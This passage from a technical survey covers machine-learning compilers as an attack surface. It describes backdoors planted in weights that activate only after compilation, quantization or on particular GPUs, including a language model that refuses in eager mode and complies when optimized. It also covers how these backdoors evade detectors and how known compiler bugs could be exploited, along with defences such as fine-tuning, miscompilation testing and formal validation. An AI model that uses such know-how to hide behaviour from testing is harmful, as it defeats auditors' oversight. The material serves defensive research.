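Chen and colleagues call these patterns natural triggers and say the compiler may introduce backdoors by accident. The name has some merit. The pattern works with many different values in the discarded pixels, so it is not limited to a single image. Anyone who has the model and the compiler can search for one, and testing the uncompiled model would not reveal it.

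The comparison with a backdoor is still misleading. A backdoor lets an attacker choose the output and get it by adding a small pattern to almost any input. Here nobody chose the output, the pattern covers about half the image, and the prediction flips between two categories to which the model already assigned almost equal probability, neither of which is clearly correct.

Near-ties are also unavoidable. If a model labels one photograph a cat and another a dog, and someone gradually blends the first into the second, the label has to change at some point. There, two scores are equal, or as nearly equal as the number format allows, and a tiny rounding difference can determine the label. Every classifier with more than one possible answer has such points. The figure of 31 in 100 therefore depends as much on the search as on the models, and a better search might find flips in the other 69. It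 would probably also find them between two GPUs with no compiler involved.

Another of Chen and colleagues' results suggests that ordinary training does not get rid of natural triggers. After they gave three classifiers some further training, a search over 1,000 inputs still found 88, 98 and 126 natural triggers.

The 80 percent figure is more puzzling, because random changes to half an image would normally move the scores far more than a compiler does, and so destroy a near-tie. The triggers may have survived because the discarded pixels had almost no effect on the gap between the two scores, or for some other reason that the paper does not explain. Until someone repeats the experiment, "disagreement at a near-tie" is a safer description than "natural backdoor".

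### Hostile weights with honest tools

Attackers can do much more if they prepare the weights. They first did this with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.014 becomes 0.01 and a weight of 0.016 becomes 0.02. Chen and colleagues cite four papers from 2021 to 2024 in which a model behaved normally at full precision and became backdoored once the user quantized it. Quantization makes large changes that an attacker can predict, and it produces a new set of weights that a user could inspect. The rounding differences from compilation are far smaller and leave no new weights file to check.

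Chen and colleagues nevertheless made a similar attack work with ordinary compilers. They prepared six image classifiers, with 0.65 to 21 million parameters, for three compilers on a CPU and a GPU. The trigger had no more effect than chance before compilation, but afterward it produced the attacker's chosen answer 96.6 to 100 percent of the time (the paper's abstract rounds this to 100). The compiled and uncompiled versions agreed on clean images at least 99.9 percent of the time.

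These results are consistent with the margin condition. The deviations measured in ordinary models are small because those models don't amplify them much, but this isn't guaranteed for every set of weights. A difference of 0.0000001 that grew tenfold in each of seven layers would reach 1. The size of δ therefore depends on the weights as well as the compiler, so an auditor cannot measure it on well-behaved models and assume the same value for a suspicious one.

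Four published backdoor detectors gave the prepared models scores similar to those of clean ones. The detectors were run before compilation, when there was no working backdoor to find, so these scores are limited evidence that the attack evades detection. At least one of the detectors, STRIP, measures how a model's outputs respond to altered inputs, so it could in principle run on the compiled version, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

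Testing with a different compiler may not reveal the attack either, because the attack could be aimed at a single combination of compiler and hardware. One classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.8 percent of triggered images when PyTorch's compiler built it for a GPU, but for only about 11 percent, roughly chance, in five other configurations. The attack also worked with two other compilers, TensorRT and IREE, and on two small language models that classify text.

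Möller and colleagues designed an attack that needs no trigger in the input. Their attacker picks a particular image in advance and prepares a model that classifies it correctly on one kind of GPU and wrongly on another. A company that tested the model on cheap GPUs and served it on expensive ones might then fail to reproduce the error when it investigated. They tried the attack with three vision models and five GPU configurations, making 100 attempts for each pair of configurations. In FP32, they report success rates above 94 percent for every pair that could differ, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance.

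The exception involved two of the five configurations, which used the same A100 chip, once normally and once with a feature that divides it into virtual GPUs. For ResNet-18, the two gave bit-for-bit identical results, so there was no difference to exploit and the attack failed completely. For the other two models, even switching to a virtual GPU changed the results enough for the attack to work.

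This attack is much narrower than the one on compilers because each backdoor affects only images chosen beforehand. The success rate stayed above 50 percent for up to four images, then fell too low to be useful. The attacker could often single out one GPU configuration from all the others, with success rates between 64 and 99 percent. Higher precision alone did not protect against the attack, which worked well in FP32.

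*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* extends the idea to seven larger language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The four tasks are judging film reviews, medical treatments, a robot's physical actions and an agent's choice of tool. Victims test the model in eager mode and then switch on an optimization to serve it. With TorchInductor, triggered inputs produced the attacker's answer 85.1 percent of the time on average. The average was 61.7 percent with CUDA Graphs, a feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays it, and 95.4 percent with 8-bit (INT8) quantization, as one would expect from the larger changes quantization makes. Models prepared for TorchInductor also gave the attacker's answer in vLLM, a popular system for serving language models, but the average fell to 55.3 percent and varied widely between models.

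Those averages call for caution. Every task had only two possible answers, and the evaluation compared the scores of just those two. Each task had 80 test questions, and each result comes from a single run. A high success rate alone is also weak evidence that the attack worked, because some of the unmodified models already gave the attacker's answer. On triggered medical questions, four of the seven unmodified models did so at least 80 percent of the time, and one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, did so every time.

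The contrast between the two modes is better evidence that the models' behavior switched under TorchInductor. After the attack, Llama-3.2-1B gave the safe medical answer to 84 percent of triggered questions in eager mode and to none under TorchInductor. Across all models and tasks, about 89 percent of triggered inputs still got the correct answer in eager mode.

The evidence for CUDA Graphs is much weaker. In eager mode, the models answered only about 59 percent of triggered inputs correctly, so the backdoor was often visible even without the optimization. With CUDA Graphs on, they gave the hostile answer 61.7 percent of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, both rates are close to chance.

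The paper does not show that an attacker can reliably control longer text. It includes one example in which a model refuses a harmful request in eager mode and complies after optimization. But in eager mode the model then offers what it just refused, so the two answers differ mostly in their opening words.

### Which defences worked

All three papers tested fine-tuning (further training) on clean data. Two also tried adding noise to the input and changing the numerical precision. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded. The last column is for TorchInductor, where the average success rate before any defence was 85 percent.

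| Defence | Chen and colleagues | Möller and colleagues | *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 24.4, 18.4 and 4.8% on three models | 0 to 6.0% after one training step | 0.6% on average, 2% at most |
| Changed precision | No defence test | 10 to 25% | 77.1% on average |
| Input noise | No defence test | Little effect when small, large effect beyond a threshold | 47.1% on average |

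In the language models, higher precision barely reduced the attack's success, but it made the backdoor work in eager mode too, where the share of triggered inputs answered correctly fell from 89.1 to 23.0 percent. That could help an auditor, because ordinary detectors might find a backdoor that is active during testing. The auditor would still need such a detector, or a lucky guess at the trigger, since the models continued to answer clean inputs correctly. In Möller and colleagues' tests, running FP32 models in a mixture of formats removed most of the backdoors, but between a tenth and a quarter remained.

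In language models, input noise cut the attack's success rate from 92 to 25 percent on Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 79 to 78 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Noise looks more promising as a defence against the image attack. Möller and colleagues' backdoors survived noise of up to about 1,000 times the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, but quickly stopped working above that level. For an FP32 value near 1, that level is about 0.0001, well under a tenth of a brightness step in an ordinary digital image. A user could probably add more noise than that without hurting accuracy. Changing the batch size was less dependable. Depending on the model and GPUs, almost all, about half, a fifth or almost none of the backdoors still worked.

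Fine-tuning did best, especially against the attack on single images. One training step left 6.0 percent of the backdoors in the vision transformer, 0.3 percent in ResNet-18 and none in EfficientNet. This makes sense because each of those backdoors depends on keeping one image very close to a tie, and almost any change to the weights will move it away. Chen and colleagues' trigger works on many images and was harder to remove. After fine-tuning, it still succeeded 24.4, 18.4 and 4.8 percent of the time, whereas chance would give about 10, 10 and 1 percent.

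The figure of 2 percent or less for language models applies only to TorchInductor. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* reports worse results for the other two optimizations. After fine-tuning, up to 12.8 percent of attacks succeeded under CUDA Graphs. Under INT8 quantization, the rate was 49.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 49.4 percent for Qwen3-8B, although it was below 5 percent for three of the seven models.

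Fine-tuning also requires data that the user trusts, and it produces a new model that needs testing again. None of the three papers reports a test against an attacker who expected fine-tuning and prepared the weights to withstand it. In earlier backdoor research, attackers and defenders often overtook each other once one side knew the other's method, which gives some reason for caution.

A simpler precaution is to run the security tests on the compiled model, with the same hardware and settings used in deployment. Any backdoor that compilation activates would then be active during the tests, but it is unknown how often existing detectors would catch it. Testers would also have to repeat the tests after every rebuild, driver update or change of GPU, because each can change which kernels run.

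## Compiler bugs that silently change a model, and how they are found

A silent miscompilation is a compiler bug that can change a model's outputs by any amount without causing a crash. The rounding differences that attackers exploit with hostile weights, by contrast, come from compilers that work as intended.

Compiler bugs that silently change a model are common. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 296 reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them, nearly one in five, PyTorch's compiler had produced wrong outputs. One such bug kept the language model OLMo from converging during training.

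### Comparing the compiled program with a reference

The usual way to find silent bugs is differential testing. A tester runs the compiled program and a slower, simpler version, called the reference, on the same inputs and compares the results. The reference may be the same model in eager execution or a plain CPU program that performs each operation without optimizations. In *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers*, Roune (2025), who led the software work on the third generation of Google's TPUs, advises against complex optimizations in the reference, because a simple program is more likely to be correct.

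Su, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *TorchProbe*, give a formal version of what the test looks for. With M for the original program and C for the compiled one, a correct compiler satisfies

M(x) = C(x) for every program M and every input x where M(x) is valid

Ordinary rounding differences break this equation all the time, so testers allow a tolerance, ε. A common rule takes the largest difference between corresponding outputs and requires

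max |M(x)ᵢ − C(x)ᵢ| ≤ ε

*Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) sets ε to 0.001 and treats any larger difference as a potential bug. A smaller ε would catch more real errors but also raise more false alarms over harmless rounding. No value prevents both missed errors and false alarms, because a harmless reordering can turn a 1 into a 0 when large numbers cancel, and one of the real XLA bugs described below can produce an error of only 0.00002.

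Invalid inputs also cause false alarms. A test generator that picks random numbers will eventually cause a program to take the square root of a negative number. The result is NaN, "not a number", which by definition does not equal itself, so a simple comparison reports a mismatch even when both programs return NaN. Infinity can instead hide a bug, because two results that overflow to infinity match even if something went wrong earlier in the calculation.

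In the first tests that Cano and colleagues ran on XLA's TPU compiler, false alarms far outnumbered real bugs. They consider even a 5 percent rate of false alarms fatal, because engineers who have wasted hours on one stop reading the alerts. Their generator now works backwards through each kernel to find safe inputs, such as x of 3 or above for a kernel that computes √(x − 3). They also made the reference imitate the TPU's approximations of functions such as the exponential. Su and colleagues avoid invalid inputs through a form of metamorphic testing, in which they add harmless branches or nested functions to a program known to be valid. They found twenty previously unknown bugs in PyTorch's compiler and Triton this way.

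### What Google's test suite missed

Google already tests XLA heavily. The source code contains more than 40,000 unit tests, which become nearly 200,000 test cases when repeated for different number formats and array shapes. Each case runs on several kinds of hardware and simulators, so one pass through the suite takes well over a million runs.

Silent errors still got through, and Cano and colleagues give two reasons. The compiler can combine operations, tile sizes and memory settings in far more ways than anyone can test. Some errors also appear only late in a long training run, which is too expensive to repeat for each code change.

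Their own search had led to fixes for 142 bugs by November 2026, with another 103 under review. Most of the resolved bugs were silent numerical errors. The table shows where the automated search found bugs.

| Part of the compiler | Share of bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level code generation | 43% | A loop overwrites a partial sum instead of adding to it |
| Graph simplification | 25% | A rewrite miscalculates how many times a loop runs |
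| Number formats and emulated arithmetic | 14% | A conversion to a narrower format goes missing |
| Code for SparseCores, extra processing units on some TPUs | 10% | Cores copy data out of step with each other |
| Custom kernels | 8% | The compiler duplicates a transpose operation |

These shares depend on where the researchers looked, so they are not an estimate of where all of XLA's bugs are. But checking the optimized graph is not enough, because at least the 43 percent of bugs in low-level code generation arose after the compiler had finished with the graph.

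### Finding bugs with the autotuner

An autotuner times many versions of a kernel to find the fastest, much as TensorRT's builder does. Google already ran one every day on the fused kernels that matter most in its production systems. Cano and colleagues added a check that compares each version's outputs with the outputs from the compiler's default settings. This works as a fuzzer, a tool that looks for bugs by trying large numbers of unusual cases, and it adds almost no overhead because the kernels are running anyway. But it cannot detect an error that the default version shares. A separate fuzzer generates artificial programs and compares them with a reference.

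Google's compiler engineers initially doubted that bugs in non-default settings would matter. Then the autotuner detected a fault in kernels that combined a convolution with a sum. The compiler had left out the record of which parts of the output a loop had already visited, to save a few bytes of memory. When the loop returned to one of those parts, it overwrote the partial sum. A few days later, before the fault was fixed, a compiler update caused it to appear in a customer's model, and the customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100.

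The engineers prioritized the next such finding. A fix was already on its way when a customer's search system began silently losing about 30 percent of its top-ranked results, and the system recovered right away.

### One write that lands in two places

One XLA bug involved a program that writes a new value to position 5 of an array of 300 numbers, with the 5 stored as an 8-bit integer.

TPUs work best on many numbers at once, so the compiler replaced the single write with a comparison across the whole array. It numbered the positions, compared each number with 5, and wrote the new value wherever they matched. Because the index was an 8-bit integer, the compiler used 8-bit integers for the numbering too. These only go from −128 to 127, after which they wrap around:

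```
position:   0 ... 127    128 ... 255    256 ... 261 ... 299
number:     0 ... 127   -128 ...  -1      0 ...   5 ...  43
```

Position 261 was also numbered 5, so the program wrote the new value there too. The fix was to number the positions with 32-bit integers.

Ordinary tests could easily miss this. In an array of 300, only indexes 0 to 43 have a second match, and the other 84 non-negative indexes that fit in 8 bits work correctly. In an array of 256 or fewer, none of these indexes has a second match. A test that checked only the intended position would also pass.

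### A correct graph and a wrong result

Some programs need to know how much a number changes when it is rounded to 16 bits. They convert x to FP16 and back to FP32, then subtract:

r = x − FP32(FP16(x))

This is useful for training models to tolerate low precision, and for storing one precise number as several less precise ones. For x = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows. Between 0.0625 and 0.125, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 2⁻¹⁴ apart, or about 0.000061. Dividing 0.1 by 2⁻¹⁴ gives 1,638.4, which rounds to 1,638. Therefore

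FP16(0.1) = 1,638 × 2⁻¹⁴ = 0.0999755859375

r = 0.1 − 0.0999755859375 ≈ 0.0000244

In a fused kernel, XLA returned 0 instead of the rounding error that the program was meant to measure. By default, XLA keeps intermediate values in 32-bit registers, so the machine code skipped both conversions and subtracted x from itself. Skipping a rounding step is often harmless, and in the earlier example of a BF16 bias it made the fused kernel more accurate.

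After XLA had finished all its graph optimizations, the graph still contained both conversions and the subtraction, so an inspector could have read it and found nothing wrong. The error appeared only when the compiler turned the fused kernel into machine code.

A tolerance of 0.001 would also have missed it. Rounding any x between −4 and 4 to FP16 produces an error of less than 0.00098, so an answer of 0 always passes, even though its relative error is 100 percent.

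### From a whole model to one instruction

Comparing a large model's wrong final output with a reference does not show which of the model's thousands of operations is at fault. Cano and colleagues narrow the search in two steps.

The first tool splits the graph into its fused kernels and runs each one separately on a TPU with artificial inputs. It starts with a quick comparison against an unfused version and uses a slower software reference only if the results disagree. For the skipped conversions, sorting the mismatches by relative error put the faulty kernel first. All 131,072 of its outputs were zero, but at least 93.7 percent should have been nonzero.

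The second tool stops the TPU at the start of the unmodified kernel, steps through it and reads intermediate values directly from the registers. Engineers would normally make the kernel write these values to memory, but that splits the kernel and changes the machine code. In this case it also made the bug disappear, because the kernel wrote the values in 16 bits, which restored the missing rounding. The register values showed that both conversions had left x unchanged. Once the engineers forced 16-bit rounding in that one kernel, every result matched the reference exactly.

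An auditor who examines a model in eager mode could be misled in the same way, because running the operations separately may remove the error that the deployed version has.

Testing kernels one at a time also misses some bugs. An operation can return the right result but write to memory that belongs to another operation, which then fails. Roune describes a second XLA tool, the bounds checker, that looks for such writes.

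### Agents that find and repair bugs

The AI agents that Cano and colleagues use on XLA found the 8-bit bug and wrote the fix. A lead agent divides the work among other agents, which read parts of the compiler's source and write fuzzers to test those parts. Most tests run on simulated TPUs, and the agents confirm their findings on real chips.

Other agents then check whether a finding is a real bug. Sometimes the test program is invalid, for example because it starts a sum from a number other than zero, and an agent corrects the fuzzer. If a finding comes from testing a low-level part of the compiler on its own, the agents must also show that an ordinary program can trigger it.

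For each confirmed bug, an agent writes a small patch and a test that fails without the patch and passes with it. To judge how serious the bug is, agents compile representative production models and check whether any use the faulty code. A separate group of agents reviews the patch before it goes to a maintainer for approval.

Without direction, the agents mostly looked for crashes, which are easy to detect, and some wrote patches hundreds of lines long, so the researchers had to direct them towards silent errors and limit the length of their patches. With a short patch and a failing test, a maintainer can confirm within seconds that the bug is real, but checking that the patch does no harm elsewhere is harder. According to Cano and colleagues, the models rarely make simple indexing mistakes when they have clear specifications and human review, but they do violate unwritten assumptions. The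 researchers do not report how many patches maintainers rejected or later had to undo.

### Bugs that appear only on a later run

Most test tools compile a program, run it once and compare the result with a reference. Li and colleagues tried five of these tools on 77 known silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler, and together the tools found 26.

They found none of the 15 bugs that arose when PyTorch turned Python code into a graph or reused an earlier graph. These bugs are hard for an inspector to catch, because if the graph is captured wrongly, machine code can match it perfectly and still not do what the Python program described. Li and colleagues then had a language model rewrite existing tests to resemble past bugs. The rewritten tests exposed 23 new silent bugs, 14 of which PyTorch's developers marked as high priority.

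Some bugs appear only after more than one run. PyTorch reuses compiled code as long as its guards, the conditions it checks before reuse, still hold. If the guards leave out an important condition, the program can run code compiled for a different situation. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with two functions that have the same structure, one for adding and one for multiplying. The program adds 6 and 3 and gets 9. It then calls the second function to multiply them, but PyTorch reuses the code for addition and returns 9 instead of 18.

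In another of their cases, which matters more for audits, a user loaded new weights into a compiled PyTorch model, but the model kept using the old ones. An auditor could have examined the new weights thoroughly without learning anything about the model that was running.

Ge and colleagues look for such bugs by running each call three ways: without compilation, with a freshly reset compiler, and with a compiler that has kept information from earlier calls. If only the last result is wrong, the kept information caused the error. They found 117 bugs in PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and MindSpore, of which 35 depended on earlier calls.

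### A compiler bug that affected Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse or less consistent. Anthropic later attributed the problems to three separate faults in a postmortem, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One was a miscompilation by XLA on TPUs, which affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The others were a routing error and a server misconfiguration. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

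The miscompilation involved an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly picks the highest-scoring candidates but does not guarantee an exact answer. Language models can use it to select the next token, so a fault there can change the text even if every score is correct. Approximate operations are also harder to test because their results are allowed to differ somewhat from an exact reference.

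Roune writes that the operation was new to XLA and evidently had too little testing, and that XLA's isolation tool would probably have identified the fault immediately. He may well be right, but someone has to suspect the compiler before running the tool, and here the first sign of trouble was a confusing mix of user complaints.

Anthropic said it would introduce more sensitive evaluations and run them in more places. Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to be relying on evaluations where it needed unit tests. The objection is reasonable, because an evaluation that measures average answer quality may barely register a fault that affects few requests, while a direct test of the faulty operation is more likely to catch it.

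### Bugs in the compilers underneath

Machine learning compilers rely on other compilers, which also have bugs. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) tested ptxas, NVIDIA's closed-source translator for PTX, with a fuzzer written entirely by AI. Lebar, who has worked on machine learning compilers at Google and OpenAI, had expected to find a handful of bugs in a few weeks. After three days he had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later he had about 80. Some probably share a bug, but many reduce to fairly ordinary instruction sequences.

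He then turned to LLVM. Because its source is public, he had 50 Claude agents read it at once. They reported a bug about every four minutes in the part for AMD's GPUs, and almost two a minute in the part for x86 processors. The search cost more than $10,000 in a few hours.

Lebar cautions that each result from the fuzzer is a program shown to compile wrongly, while the agents only judge that something is a bug and are sometimes wrong. The agents' findings were also less serious on average than the fuzzer's, and he had checked only about 20 percent of those for x86.

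One of the 30 or so agent findings Lebar had examined was very serious. LLVM could turn an atomic store, which writes a value in one indivisible step, into two ordinary stores. Another thread might then read the value when only half of it had been updated. Lebar estimates that this would be harmless 99 percent of the time and corrupt data otherwise, which would make the bug very hard to trace. In a June 2026 update, he wrote that a newer Claude model seemed to find bugs of medium or high severity for about a fifth of the cost, though with "very large error bars".

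The fuzzer used random programs, so its results do not show how often ptxas damages real models. However, NVIDIA's release notes for *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* confirm that serious bugs do reach users. They describe a compiler bug that could leave old or corrupted values in registers when a kernel's threads took different paths through nested branches. The bug was present in eleven releases, starting with version 12.8. The same update fixed the cuBLAS library, which had ignored a scaling factor in some 4-bit matrix multiplications. NVIDIA does not say whether either bug was related to Lebar's reports.

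### What a known bug is worth to an attacker

These differences between the inspected model and the running one are accidental, but a model's author who knows about a compiler bug could exploit it by including the operations that trigger it. The device would then perform a different calculation from the one in the graph. As in the attacks through prepared weights, the victim would be using the official compiler, but the effect could be much larger than a rounding difference. The 8-bit bug, for instance, replaces a number in the array with a completely different one.

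Such an attack would have practical limits. Most of the bugs described here depend on particular operations, array shapes or number formats, so the attacker would usually need to control the graph. Someone who supplied only weights for a standard model would have fewer options, although some bugs do depend on particular values. One XLA bug returned NaN for the tangent of a complex number whose imaginary part was above about 44.36. The victim would also need the right compiler version and hardware, and an update could end the attack at any time. None of these studies reports anyone using a miscompilation this way.

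Open-source compilers have an advantage once a bug is known. AMD had fixed five of the bugs Lebar reported by the time he wrote his article, and users could apply those fixes themselves. Users of ptxas have to wait for NVIDIA to release a fix. Lebar has published his test programs, so people can check whether a bug affects them, but attackers can also use them as a list of programs that the compiler miscompiles.

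Attackers can run the same kind of search. A maintainer has to deal with hundreds of findings, many of them trivial or mistaken, whereas an attacker needs only one that works and has no reason to report it. An attacker who contributes code to a compiler could also add a bug on purpose. A bug such as an integer that is too narrow looks like an ordinary mistake, whereas a reviewer who noticed a hidden trigger like ImpNet's would have good reason to suspect malice.

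## Checking that graph transformations preserve the model

Testing compares a compiled model with its source only on the inputs tested, whereas a proof can cover every input, including a backdoor trigger that no random sample would contain. Several tools now produce such proofs automatically for the graph stage of compilation, when the compiler rearranges operations on whole tensors before generating machine code.

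### Translation validation

Translation validation checks one compilation at a time. Let S be the program that enters the compiler, or one of its passes, and T the program that comes out. For an input x, write B(S, x) for the set of behaviours that the rules of the language allow S to have, and B(T, x) for those of T. The compilation is correct if

B(T, x) ⊆ B(S, x) for every input x

Every behaviour of T must be one that S allows. The two sets of behaviours need not be equal, because a source program often allows more than one behaviour. If S adds up an array and its language permits any order, T may use just one order. If S reads uninitialised memory, the language may leave the outcome undefined, and then T may do anything. When S allows exactly one result for each input, the condition becomes M(x) = C(x), the strictest of Chen and colleagues' three grades of sameness. A compiler that inserts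 a backdoor violates this condition on inputs that contain the trigger.

Translation validation is older than machine learning compilers. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied it to the GNU C compiler by comparing the intermediate form of a program before and after each pass. His validator used a few heuristics to infer what each pass had done, without information from the optimizer. Clément (2022), in *Translation Validation of Tensor Programming Languages*, instead had the compiler for the tensor language Halide add annotations that link each array assignment in the generated code to the definition it implements. Annotations from an untrusted compiler are safe to use only if a false one makes the check fail.

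Many validators use an SMT solver for the last step. An SMT solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula about numbers, arrays and functions. Given the formula "T does something on input x that S does not allow", the solver may find such an x, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

Validators often run out of time. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a validator for LLVM that unrolls loops only up to a fixed number of rounds, so it can miss a bug that needs more. It can also time out on wide integers and long instruction sequences, according to *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026). That paper's tool, Trivet, has a language model write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust the language model. Lean proofs can cover integers of any width, as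 well as loops.

Developers can also prove that a compiler's rewrite rules are correct before releasing it. Much of a graph optimizer is a list of such rules, such as "remove two transposes in a row". A proof covers every graph to which the rule applies and adds no time to later compilations, and attempting one can expose a mistake in the rule. But these proofs do not show that the compiler binary contains only proved rules. A binary like ImpNet's could apply a malicious rule alongside the proved ones. Validating each compilation would catch the malicious rewrite, as long as the validator receives the compiler's real input and output.

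### A validator for MLIR

TensorFlow, TFLite and IREE use MLIR, an open-source framework for building compilers. These compilers translate a program through a series of sub-languages, called dialects, from operations on whole tensors down to loops and memory buffers. The validator mlir-tv checks such a step without hints from the compiler. It turns the versions of a function before and after the step into formulas, then uses an SMT solver to look for an input on which the new version breaks the condition above.

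In these formulas, a tensor is a function from positions to values, with the positions numbered row by row. The transpose of an N by N tensor t is then

transpose(t)[i] = t[(i mod N) × N + ⌊i / N⌋]

For N = 3, position 1 of the result (row 0, column 1) takes its value from position 1 × 3 + 0 = 3 of t (row 1, column 0). The formula is equally short for a tensor of any size.

Floating-point arithmetic is harder to express. A solver can simulate it bit by bit, but the formulas become very large, and an exact simulation would reject reorderings that machine learning compilers make on purpose. So mlir-tv treats addition as an unknown function, and the solver searches for any function that would make the two versions differ. If none exists, the transformation is correct no matter how addition works.

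With no restrictions at all, that would be too strict. Suppose the compiler changes a + b to b + a. The solver could choose the function that returns its first argument, and report a difference that real addition never produces. The tool therefore builds in the fact that order does not matter:

add(x, y) = f(x, y) & f(y, x)

Here f is the unknown function, and & combines two strings of bits, keeping a 1 only where both have a 1. Swapping x and y leaves the result unchanged, so the solver can no longer find a false counterexample.

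The tool also saves work by representing numbers with fewer bits. The two versions of this program involve at most four different numbers: a, b and the result from each version. Two bits can distinguish four numbers, so the solver does not need 32. On 57 small test cases, the abstract encoding was on average 13.6 times as fast as exact simulation, and using the smallest workable number of bits made it 2.2 times as fast as always using 32.

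For the sum of a whole array, mlir-tv uses another unknown function and can require it to give the same answer for any order of the elements. Every successful check is a proof under these assumptions, but a failed check may be a false alarm, because actual addition has properties that the unknown function lacks. After a failure, the tool adds detail and tries again, for example by writing out a short sum as a series of ordinary additions.

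The developers ran mlir-tv on MLIR's own unit tests, which contain 2,467 pairs of functions, with a 30-second limit. The tool validated 433 pairs, failed on 8 and timed out on 8. About 82 percent got no verdict, presumably in large part because the tool supports only 99 operations. For tensors of unknown size, it considered sizes only up to 100, so it could miss a bug that needs a larger array, like XLA's 8-bit index bug.

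Some of the failures were real bugs. Floating-point formats have two zeros, +0.0 and −0.0. MLIR simplified x + 0.0 to x, but if x is −0.0, the sum is +0.0 and the simplified program returns −0.0. This would affect few models, though dividing 1 by the two zeros gives opposite infinities. MLIR's developers corrected the rule after the report. Other transformations mishandled NaN and minus infinity. Writing the formulas also exposed gaps in MLIR's documentation, which did not make clear, for instance, when cloning a buffer makes the original read-only. The validator's developers had to choose a definition for some operations, because a validator can only check a program against a definition of what it means.

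The developers then tested seven transformations on each of three complete models, a text classifier and the image models SqueezeNet and MobileNet. To keep the formulas manageable, they split the programs into functions of about ten instructions. The text classifier passed all seven checks. The other two models each passed five and failed the last two because of unsupported operations. One of the transformations would also have failed without an exception for the zero problem. All three models are tiny by current standards, and the tool covers only transformations that do not depend on the hardware.

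### Proving a rule for tensors of every shape

XLA runs its algebraic simplifier pass whenever it compiles a program. The pass's rules are a known source of bugs, as a search by Cano and colleagues showed. The developers rely on unit tests and keep the rules narrow. For example, one padding rule applies only in simple cases, and the developers explain in a source code comment that they chose not to reason about the others.

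Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, built a tool that proves such rules automatically for tensors of any size and any rank, which is the number of axes (a list has rank 1 and a matrix has rank 2). They give an example of a false rule that holds for lists. One side keeps the first half of each axis, and the other keeps every second element. Both sides then set to zero every element whose index is at least 1 on all axes. From the list (1, 2, 3, 4), one side keeps (1, 2), the other keeps (1, 3), and both end with (1, 0). For a 4 by 4 matrix containing the numbers 1 to 16 in order, the results are

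```
first half:   1  2        every second:   1  3
              5  0                        9  0
```

This rule would have passed a check that covered only lists. Checking every rank separately is impossible, so TensorRight calculates a rank beyond which no further checks are needed.

A true rule shows how. Padding the start of a tensor with L₁ zeros and then with L₂ more is the same as padding it once with L₁ + L₂:

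pad(pad(Y, L₁), L₂) ⇒ pad(Y, L₁ + L₂), if L₁ ≥ 0 and L₂ ≥ 0

With Y = (7, 8), L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 2, both sides give (0, 0, 0, 7, 8). The condition matters because XLA also permits negative padding, which removes elements. If L₁ = −1 and L₂ = 1, the left side removes the 7 and adds a zero, giving (0, 8), while the right side leaves (7, 8) unchanged.

To prove the rule, TensorRight compares the two sides at an arbitrary position a of the output:

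left: if a ≥ L₂ and a ≥ L₁ + L₂, then Y[a − L₁ − L₂], otherwise 0

right: if a ≥ L₁ + L₂, then Y[a − L₁ − L₂], otherwise 0

The proof for a single axis is short. Since L₁ is not negative, a ≥ L₁ + L₂ implies a ≥ L₂, so the extra condition on the left makes no difference. The solver treats positions and sizes as arbitrary whole numbers and Y as an unknown function, so one proof covers lists of every length.

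With more axes, a comparison such as a ≥ L₂ is true only if it holds on every axis. A true comparison stays true when any axis is dropped, and a false one stays false as long as an axis on which it fails remains. The rule has two different comparisons, so at most two axes are needed to keep both results the same. Any counterexample with three or more axes can therefore be reduced to one with two, so if the rule has no counterexample with one or two axes, it has none at all.

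In general, the number of axes to check is

k = m + n(n − 1)/2, or 1 if that is zero

where m is the number of different comparisons and n the number of different positions at which the rule reads the same tensor. The second term is there because dropping an axis must not make two positions with different values coincide. For the padding rule, m = 2 and n = 1, so k = 2. This is more than the rule needs, since one comparison implies the other, but an unnecessary check does no harm. If a rule has several groups of axes that play different roles, TensorRight calculates k for each group and checks all the combinations.

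The simplifier has 175 rules. Arora and colleagues could express 121 of them in TensorRight's language and proved 115, about two thirds of the total. TensorRight proved 108 of these in under a second each, and the slowest took 23 seconds. Of two earlier automatic systems, TASO could express 14 of the rules and check 6, and PET could express 18 and check 16. Both could check rules only for tensors of fixed rank. Three of TensorRight's six failures were timeouts, mainly on rules with division or remainders, and the other three involved sums that it could not yet simplify. TensorRight also proved a version of the padding rule from the "cowardly" comment that works without the restriction.

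More than half of the 54 rules it could not express depend on a tensor's memory layout. They include rules with reshape, which regroups a tensor's elements into a different shape and is very common in real models. Proofs are only partly automatic for rules that sum over an axis of unknown length. For 13 of 17 such rules, the user had to supply a hint matching the terms on one side with those on the other, and for the remaining four, the user had to finish the proof.

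A proved rule can also differ from what the compiler does. People rewrote the rules by hand in TensorRight's language, but XLA runs its own C++ version, which could contain a mistake that the rewritten rule lacks. TensorRight also treats floating-point values as real numbers and integers as unbounded, so its proofs don't cover rounding or overflow. This kind of proof would probably have missed XLA's 8-bit bug, in which indices wrapped around.

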